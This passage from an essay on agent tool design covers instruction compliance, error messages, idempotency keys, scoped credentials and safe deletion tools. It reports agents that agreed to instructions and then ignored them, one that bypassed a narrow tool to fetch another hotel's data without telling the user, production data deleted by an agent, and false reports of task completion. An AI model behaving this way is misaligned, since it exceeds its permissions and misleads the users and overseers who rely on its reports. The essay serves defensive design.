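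Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested instructions about how to do a task, such as opening each file individually instead of using a script. Under the default conditions, none of six models from 2024 and 2025 obeyed. In each of its ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction and then ignored it. When Shin varied the instruction's content and position, content explained 35.8% of the variation in compliance and position explained 8.9%. Those shares depend on which instructions and positions Shin chose to compare, so they don't mean that content always matters four times as much as position.

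Compliance rose much more, from zero to 75%, when Shin removed the tools that let a model delegate the reading. That is a good reason not to rely on text for a rule that software could enforce.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), the largest study of position, used 1,080 scenarios in which a model could follow only one of several conflicting instructions. Two lines might ask for different styles of field name, for example, or name different tools to call first. The researchers kept the wording fixed and moved the lines between the system prompt, the user's message, a tool's result and a saved note. They tested 14 open-weight models from three families, most of them with reasoning switched on and off.

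When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the cases where they followed one of the two. When the lines were in separate messages, the models followed the first in only 23% to 63% of those cases.

When a system prompt at the start conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model followed the later line in most cases, although developers generally expect the system prompt to outrank everything else. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the system prompt when they followed one of the two instructions. On tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, all 14 models followed an instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when the same text, labelled as the operator's policy, opened the conversation as a user message.

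The models also rarely mentioned the conflict. The researchers found that at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the disagreement or hedged. A user whose request overrides a safety rule in the system prompt will therefore usually not be told about the conflict.

Laddha and colleagues didn't test tool descriptions, and the most capable hosted models may behave differently, but their results are still a reason to avoid conflicting instructions. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, so a rule in a tool's description may end up in the same message as the developer's rules. If the developer's instruction is to free up space quickly and the tool's description requires checking with the user first, the agent may not follow the more cautious instruction. Writing each rule once, in one place, at least prevents two versions from becoming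 inconsistent.

### What a useful error message contains

Unlike text placed elsewhere, an error message arrives when the agent is about to decide what to do next. In the experiment by Gorski and colleagues, programmers mostly fixed their insecure code after a warning that gave the location, the risk and a replacement.

Anthropic recommends much the same for agents. An error should make clear what to change, with an example of correct input if the format was wrong, and shouldn't consist of a bare code or a dump of the program's internal state. Suppose an agent tries to delete a production volume with a tool meant for test volumes. Here are two possible replies:

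```
Error 403: operation not permitted

Nothing was deleted. "vol-7f3a" is a production volume, and this
tool deletes only test volumes. To see the test volumes, call
list_volumes(env="test"). If the user asked for this volume to be
deleted, tell them that you cannot do it.
```

After the first reply, an agent might reasonably suspect a problem with its credentials and look for other ones, which is roughly what happened at PocketOS. The second reply rules out that explanation, confirms that nothing has changed, and gives the agent two acceptable ways to continue.

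Advice to make errors "actionable" can backfire when the refusal is deliberate. Many command-line programs end a refusal message with a hint like "use `--force` to override". A person may pause, but an agent trying to finish its task now knows exactly how to skip the check. If the tool should refuse until somebody approves, the message should direct the agent to ask the user.

The message should also contain the important fact itself, not a link to it. Orlanski and colleagues found that after a failed run, GPT-5.6 Luna returned to the library within three commands less than 11% of the time, even with the longer prompt that told it to read the documentation.

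There is little direct evidence that better error messages help agents recover. In the schema-first experiment, detailed errors made no difference, but the model was too weak for a fair test. Orlanski and colleagues traced none of the 810 failures to a misleading error message, but that shows only that such messages were rare or harmless in that study. The case for good error messages rests mainly on evidence from programmers, developers' experience and common sense.

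A result that is cut short needs a message too. Anthropic limits tool responses in Claude Code to 25,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text) by default, and recommends that shortened responses include instructions for narrowing the search. Without such a message, an agent can easily mistake a partial result for a complete one. For example, if it checks which volumes are used by databases and gets only the first 50 results, it may wrongly conclude that the volume it wants to delete is unused.

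### Errors that leave the outcome open

An error that leaves the outcome open can lead to a duplicate payment like this:

1. The agent calls `send_payment`.
2. The payment service transfers the money and sends back a confirmation.
3. The connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the application reports a timeout.
4. The agent treats the timeout as a failure and sends the same call again.
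5. The service transfers the money a second time and reports success.

To the agent, this looks just like a payment that failed once and then went through. Models in Lia and Roy Dipta's simulations often retried this way without checking.

A tool can reduce the ambiguity by using different messages for different outcomes. After "No money was sent", the agent can safely try again. After "The payment may have gone through; look up reference 8841 before retrying", it knows to check first, and how. If a tool is sending ten emails and fails at the sixth, the message should list the five people who have already received one, so that a retry doesn't email them again.

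However, the tool can't always deliver such a message. In the example above, the payment service's response was lost when the connection failed, so the agent saw only the application's generic timeout. The instruction to check before retrying therefore has to be in the agent's context before the call, and the tool's description is the natural place for it.

Semantic misuse produces no error message, so a warning about deleting the wrong volume has to reach the agent before it writes the call. The exception is when the tool pauses the deletion and describes what it is about to delete.

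## Which designs prevent misuse or limit its damage?

A warning fails if the agent never reads it or gives it too little weight. Some designs still work in those cases. Many of the ideas behind them come from cryptography, where "misuse-resistant" has two meanings.

### Two senses of misuse resistance

NaCl (pronounced "salt") is a cryptographic library that leaves programmers few decisions. Acar and colleagues tested its Python version, PyNaCl. The library's `box` function encrypts a message for one recipient and lets that recipient detect tampering. The caller supplies the message, the recipient's public key, the sender's secret key and a nonce, which is a value to use only once. The library fixes everything else, including the cipher. `box` has no parameter for a mode, so programmers can't pick ECB by accident.

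The nonce can still go wrong. AES-GCM, a widely used scheme, turns the key and the nonce into a stream of random-looking bits, k, and combines it with the message by exclusive-or (⊕), which cancels itself out when applied twice. If a program encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, both get the same k:

```
c1 ⊕ c2 = (m1 ⊕ k) ⊕ (m2 ⊕ k) = m1 ⊕ m2
```

An eavesdropper who holds both encrypted messages, c1 and c2, can therefore compute the difference between the originals without the key and often work out both. The repetition also reveals enough to forge new messages.

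AES-GCM-SIV tolerates a repeated nonce. It first computes a tag from the key, the nonce and the whole message, then derives the stream from that tag. Two different messages get different streams even if they share a nonce, so an eavesdropper learns only whether someone sent the same message twice. However, the program has to process the whole message before it can output any of the encrypted version.

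`box` removes dangerous choices, while AES-GCM-SIV leaves a choice in place but makes the wrong one much less harmful. Tools need both kinds of protection, because a designer can remove the `env` parameter from a deletion tool, but someone still has to specify which volume to delete and will sometimes get it wrong.

### SWE-agent's edit command

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of an interface built for models. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing code, and asked it to fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. It fixed 18.0% of 300 bugs with these commands and 11.0% with an ordinary Linux command line.

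Its edit command works like this:

1. The agent gives a first line, a last line and the replacement text.
2. The tool runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors such as bad indentation.
3. If the edit introduces a serious error, the tool discards it, shows the agent the error and the surrounding code, and asks for another attempt.
4. Otherwise, it applies the edit and displays the new version.

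Without the linter, the agent fixed 15.0% of the bugs, and without any edit command it fixed 10.3%. The linter's three-point gain amounts to nine bugs, so its exact benefit is uncertain. But failed edits tended to lead to more failed edits. The agent eventually succeeded at an edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time if its first try failed. Harder edits fail more often, which probably explains part of that drop.

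A linter can't catch valid code that does the wrong thing, so the edit command prevents something like interface misuse but not semantic misuse. When GPT-4o sorted the unsolved attempts by cause, it attributed 52.0% to incorrect or overly specific solutions.

The experiment also showed that an interface people like can hurt an agent's performance. The agent fixed 15.7% of bugs with no special search tool, but only 12.0% with one that stepped through matches one at a time, as text editors do. With that tool, the agent tended to look at every match until it ran out of budget.

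*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes a later coding agent with a stricter form of edit. The agent has to read a file before editing it, then name the file, quote the text it wants to replace and give the new text. An agent that is wrong about the file's contents will usually quote text that isn't there, so the edit has nothing to replace. Zup's team found that tool design improved reliability more than prompt changes alone, though this is a company's account of its own product.

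### Allowed values and constrained output

The simplest restriction is a fixed list of allowed values in the schema. An application can reject calls that use other values, or prevent them with *constrained decoding*, which rules out every candidate token that would break the schema before the model chooses the next one.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, 79% to 100% of outputs fitted the schema, depending on the model. With it, all outputs did. Some values also improved, because models that had written prices as text now had to write numbers. But when a task called for a web search and then an email, the smallest model still made only the search. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

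Larger models gain less from constrained output because they rarely break a schema. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that constraining calls made no difference to the share that were correct (0.0 points) when models already wrote well-formed ones. Constraints can also make answers less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested small models on tasks with checkable answers. According to the summary in *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), constraining the models under 3 billion parameters made every output valid but left fewer answers correct.

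The computing time can be short. One of the two programs Chavan tried prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while the other took seconds.

A more serious safety problem is that constraining a model can turn an error that software would have caught into semantic misuse that nobody sees. The train tool, for example, allows only "first" and "second" class, so a constrained model has to write one of those even if the user wants business class. A list of allowed values should therefore include an option such as "not_listed" whenever a request might not fit.

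### One tool per task

When a tool has an `action` field, the agent chooses the operation with an argument instead of by picking a tool. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this by rewriting 168 operations as 32 sets of tools that could all do the same things, then giving nine open-weight models the same 2,748 tasks with each set. Merging all the tools for a subject area into one lowered the success rate by a median of 19 percentage points. Splitting tools did little harm, even when it produced ten times as many.

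Most of the failures with merged tools were visible. Several models kept calling an operation by its old name, as if it were still a separate tool, and couldn't recover when the software rejected the call. Qwen3-4B fell from 77% to 36%, but adding one sentence to the prompt to explain the format restored 28 of the 41 points. The newest models tested, from the Qwen3.5 family, lost less than 7 points, but they fell to between 20% and 25% when the merged tool also put its arguments in a nested object.

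The experiment shows that merged tools make agents fail more, but not that they make agents delete more of the wrong things. The main safety reason to split tools is that an application can then easily allow one and hold another for approval. With a single `manage_volume` tool, it has to inspect the arguments of every call.

Designers can split functions into too many tools. Anthropic advises against wrapping every function of an existing API as its own tool. It suggests, for example, replacing separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event with one `schedule_event` tool that finds a free slot and books it. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of dividing the same functions among tools, using nine models small enough to run on local hardware and tasks in settings such as smart homes and warehouses.

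| Interface | Tools | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool per operation | 8–10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| One per kind of task | 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| One for reading, one for writing | 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| One for everything | 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

The four-tool version did best, but it also often needed fewer calls. In one smart-home task, it took three calls, while the finest division took eight and the two coarsest took five. The difference in calls may also explain why the study found a drawback to fine division that Liu and colleagues did not, since most of their splits left the number of calls unchanged. One of the four tools, `manage_automation`, still had an `action` field.

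Designers should probably combine steps that always belong together and separate operations with different consequences, such as checking a volume's size and erasing it. The effects vary so much between models that candidate sets of tools are worth testing. Liu and colleagues found that testing each set on about a hundred real requests ranked them nearly as well as the full test did.

### Separate tools for reading and writing

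Reading and writing are the most useful operations to separate. The application can then let an agent read anything it needs without interruption and check only the calls that change something. In the test by Paschalides and colleagues, agents completed more tasks with the read/write pair than with the single tool, so this separation doesn't have to make a tool harder to use.

Separating read and write tools is reliable only if the read tool uses a credential that doesn't allow writes. Otherwise, a "read" tool that accepts any database query could still delete rows.

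### References issued by the system

If a tool accepts free-text identifiers, an agent can pass one it guessed or found in an old file. A designer can instead have a lookup tool issue a reference for each volume, and have the deletion tool accept only those references. A call with an invented identifier then fails.

This adds a lookup call, which mostly didn't cause new errors in tests by Liu and colleagues. Qwen3-4B succeeded in 77% of tasks with or without the extra lookup, and the models that handled the lookup did at least as well as with the original tools.

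Anthropic found that Claude retrieved the right items more often when tools identified them by meaningful names, or even simple numbers, instead of random strings of letters and digits. A reference such as `test/search-index-old` is easier to copy correctly than `vol-7f3a`, and a person reading the log can see from it what the agent was about to delete.

A reference proves that the volume exists, but not that the user meant that one, because an agent can still choose the wrong row from an accurate list. A designer could borrow from Zup's edit command and have the deletion tool also ask for the name the user gave, refusing if the name and reference don't match. This helps only if the agent takes the name from the request, since a name and reference copied from the same row will always match.

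### Trial runs and confirmations

In a trial run, the tool reports what a call would do without carrying it out. For a call that deletes a volume, the report might give the volume's name, its size, when it was last used and which services depend on it. The tool can automatically refuse some calls at this point, for instance if a running service uses the volume.

A trial run must not be able to cause damage. In the Prisma case, the agent had to supply the address of a scratch database and gave the live database's address instead. The tool should create its own scratch copy.

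The natural next step is to separate the proposal from the action:

1. The agent proposes a deletion.
2. The tool does a trial run and returns a report with a proposal number.
3. Somebody approves that number.
4. The software deletes exactly what the report described, or refuses if the volume has changed since.

The fourth step ensures that the deleted target is the one that was approved. If the agent had to write the call again, it could name a different target.

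Extra steps can confuse weaker models. In the most elaborate version that Liu and colleagues tried, an agent had to open a transaction, write each argument in a separate call and then commit. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 77% to 28%, and some older models' rates fell almost to zero, though the newest models coped. Many of those failures were broken transactions, such as one the agent opened and never committed. For deletions, that failure is at least safe, because an uncommitted transaction deletes nothing.

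### Keys that make repeats harmless

An *idempotency key* prevents a retried request from repeating an action. The caller attaches this key, a label for one intended action, to the first request and every retry. The service carries out the action the first time and returns the original result for any later request with the same key.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) simulated six services, including billing, email and software deployment, with failures that could lead to duplicates. Eleven kinds of action needed a key, but only two accepted one in the first version of the services, while all eleven did in the second. The table shows how often four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caused a duplicate.

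| What went wrong | Few actions accept keys | All accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| The action worked, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The action worked, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The first request was still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Nothing in the first version could have helped the agent with the last row, because it saw only a success. A more careful model would not have solved the fourth row either, because it could check for the payment, find nothing and try again just before the first request takes effect. Waiting longer before checking helps, but when delays varied widely, even an hour's wait left duplicates in 16% of runs.

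Agents attached keys in 98% of runs where the services accepted them, without special instruction. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or invented a new key for the retry. Li therefore suggests that the application attach the key.

Software then needs a rule for what counts as the same action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent, the type of action, its content and a block of time. If the blocks are an hour long, a retry just after the hour gets a new key and may repeat the action, while two identical payments that the user wanted in the same hour become one. Keys in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) last 24 hours by default, which creates the same trade-off. A proposal number avoids most of these problems because it belongs to one decision.

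A key does nothing about a wrong target. It ensures that the agent deletes the wrong volume only once.

### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the tool disconnects and hides the volume, and a separate process erases the data some days later. Until then, one call restores the volume. If a service needed the volume, disconnecting it breaks the service, which prompts somebody to investigate while recovery is still possible. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway offered this delay in its dashboard but not in its API.

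The delay uses storage and can conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data. It also prevents an agent from freeing up space immediately. The tool should return a message explaining that the space has not been freed yet, or the agent may delete something else. Few other actions can wait for days, though an email tool could hold outgoing messages for a few minutes.

### Credentials for one environment

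Servers often check whether a caller has permission to act on the target it names. This check can't detect that the caller named the wrong target if its credential covers both that target and the intended one.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested a hotel system with and without a tool parameter for choosing the hotel. The agent worked for a user who had access to three hotels but was dealing with only one, and it received an ordinary-sounding request for figures from another. With the parameter, the agent asked for the other hotel's figures in 26 of 41 trials. The server checked permissions correctly and supplied the figures every time, because the user had access to all three hotels. When the parameter was removed and the tool took the hotel from the session, no call through the tool returned another hotel's data in 56 trials. The study is mainly about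 attackers, but an agent that picked the wrong hotel by mistake would pass the same permission check.

The old security principle of *least privilege* says that a program should have only the access its job requires. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues for applying it to agents task by task. For storage volumes, this means a credential that works only on the test system. The drawback is that somebody has to issue and renew more credentials, and work that spans two environments needs two sessions.

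### Repairing `manage_volume`

The badly designed tool was `manage_volume(action, id, env="production", force=true)`. These changes repair it:

1. *List the allowed actions.* A guessed word such as "remove", which could have caused semantic misuse, is now interface misuse.
2. *Split the tool.* An agent that wants to know how full a disk is now calls a tool that can't erase anything. This stops semantic misuse through the wrong action, and the `action` field disappears.
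3. *Remove `env` and `force`, and give the deletion tool a credential for the test system only.* Semantic misuse that would have destroyed live data becomes an execution failure.
4. *Replace `id` with a reference from the listing tool.* A guessed or outdated identifier also becomes an execution failure.
5. *Refuse to delete a volume that a service is using.* This turns another part of semantic misuse into execution failures.
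6. *Have the tool propose a deletion, and let the application carry it out once the user approves.* The user can now catch semantic misuse that looks normal to software.
7. *Use the proposal number as an idempotency key.* If an execution failure leaves the outcome unclear, a retry does no harm.
8. *Keep deleted volumes for seven days.* This stops no class of error, but it limits the damage from any semantic misuse that remains.

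The result is three tools:

```
list_volumes(env)          env: "test" or "production"
"Lists volumes with their names, sizes, last use and the services
using them. Changes nothing. Returns a volume_ref for each."
```

propose_test_volume_deletion(volume_ref)
"Asks the user to approve deleting one unused test volume. Deletes
nothing itself. An approved deletion includes the backups. The user
can reverse it for 7 days; the space becomes free after that."

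restore_test_volume(volume_ref)
"Restores a test volume deleted in the last 7 days."
```

The agent can list production volumes, so it can recognise when a user asks it to delete one and explain that it can't. No tool lets the agent approve its own proposal.

### Following 100 wrong-target calls

Suppose agents make 100 calls to delete the wrong volume, 40 of them on production volumes and 60 on test volumes. All the numbers here are invented.

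| Layer | Calls it stops | Calls left |
|---|---|---|
| Credential for the test system only | 40 | 60 |
| References issued by the system | 15 | 45 |
| Refusal if a service is using the volume | 15 | 30 |
| Approval by a user who reads carefully | 18 | 12 |
| Recovery within seven days | 9 | 3 |

Three test volumes are lost for good. If the user is tired and catches only 6 of the 30 bad proposals, 24 deletions go ahead, and six test volumes are lost when the same three-quarters are recovered.

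If the restricted credential is removed and every other layer stops the same share of calls as in the table, five volumes are lost, including two that hold live data. The total barely changes, but the harm is far greater. This is a reason to start with the credential, which also doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

Multiplying shares like this assumes that the layers fail independently, but real layers often don't. If someone has stored customer records on a test volume called `old-test-2`, the name can mislead both the agent and the user, and it may be a month before anyone notices the records are gone. The real losses could then be well above three.

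### Where these designs stop working

*Other routes.* A narrow tool limits an agent only if the agent has no broader way to do the same thing. An agent with a general command line or a powerful credential can bypass a carefully designed deletion tool. In 12 of the 56 hotel trials without a hotel parameter, the agent went outside the tool to get the other hotel's data, which the test setup had left possible, and didn't tell the user. Whether agents went around their limits varied by model. Baig and colleagues also ran Claude 15 times with a command line and 15 times without, and it stayed within its limits in all 30 runs. A designer can't count on the next model to do the same, so the limit has to be in the credential, where the agent can't change it. Coding agents need a command line, and Zup's team manages the risk by blocking certain commands and, in one mode, asking a person to approve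 each command.

*Confirmation by the same agent.* If an agent wrongly believes that a volume belongs to the test system, it will probably answer yes to "Are you sure?" because it is relying on the same belief. In Li's results, the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, which suggests that such a check helps little. A confirmation is more useful when it adds new information, such as the trial run's report, or involves a person who knows what the volume is for.

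Automatic checks can make an agent less careful. Li added a safeguard that told the model it would verify the outcome before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then almost stopped asking a human operator for help when a request might still be in progress. The safeguard couldn't detect unfinished requests either, so the duplicate rate in those cases rose from 50% to 71%.

Users may stop checking prompts carefully if they see too many. Suppose that 900 correct deletions accompany the 100 wrong ones. The first three layers let through 30 wrong proposals, so the user sees 930 in total, and 1 in 31 is wrong. Someone who has approved thirty good proposals in a row has little reason to study the next one. Zhang and colleagues note that people tend to reject or switch off security measures that are too much trouble. Prompts are best kept for the few actions that no other layer can make safe.

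*Blocked work.* Strict rules also stop calls that the user wanted. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that blocks any action without a good enough way to undo it. The gate relies on a hand-written table of which tools reverse which. Six models were tested on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. With the gate, average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.35 to 0.46, while the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

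These scores measure completed tasks, not the harm the gate prevented. A strong agent can do worse under such a rule because most of its irreversible actions are correct, and the gate blocks them along with the mistakes. Delayed deletion solves part of this problem, since an action that people can undo no longer needs blocking. For actions that can't be undone, a designer has to count the legitimate requests a tool blocks as well as the mistakes it prevents. Users who can't get their work done with the narrow tool will ask for a broader one or give the agent a command line.
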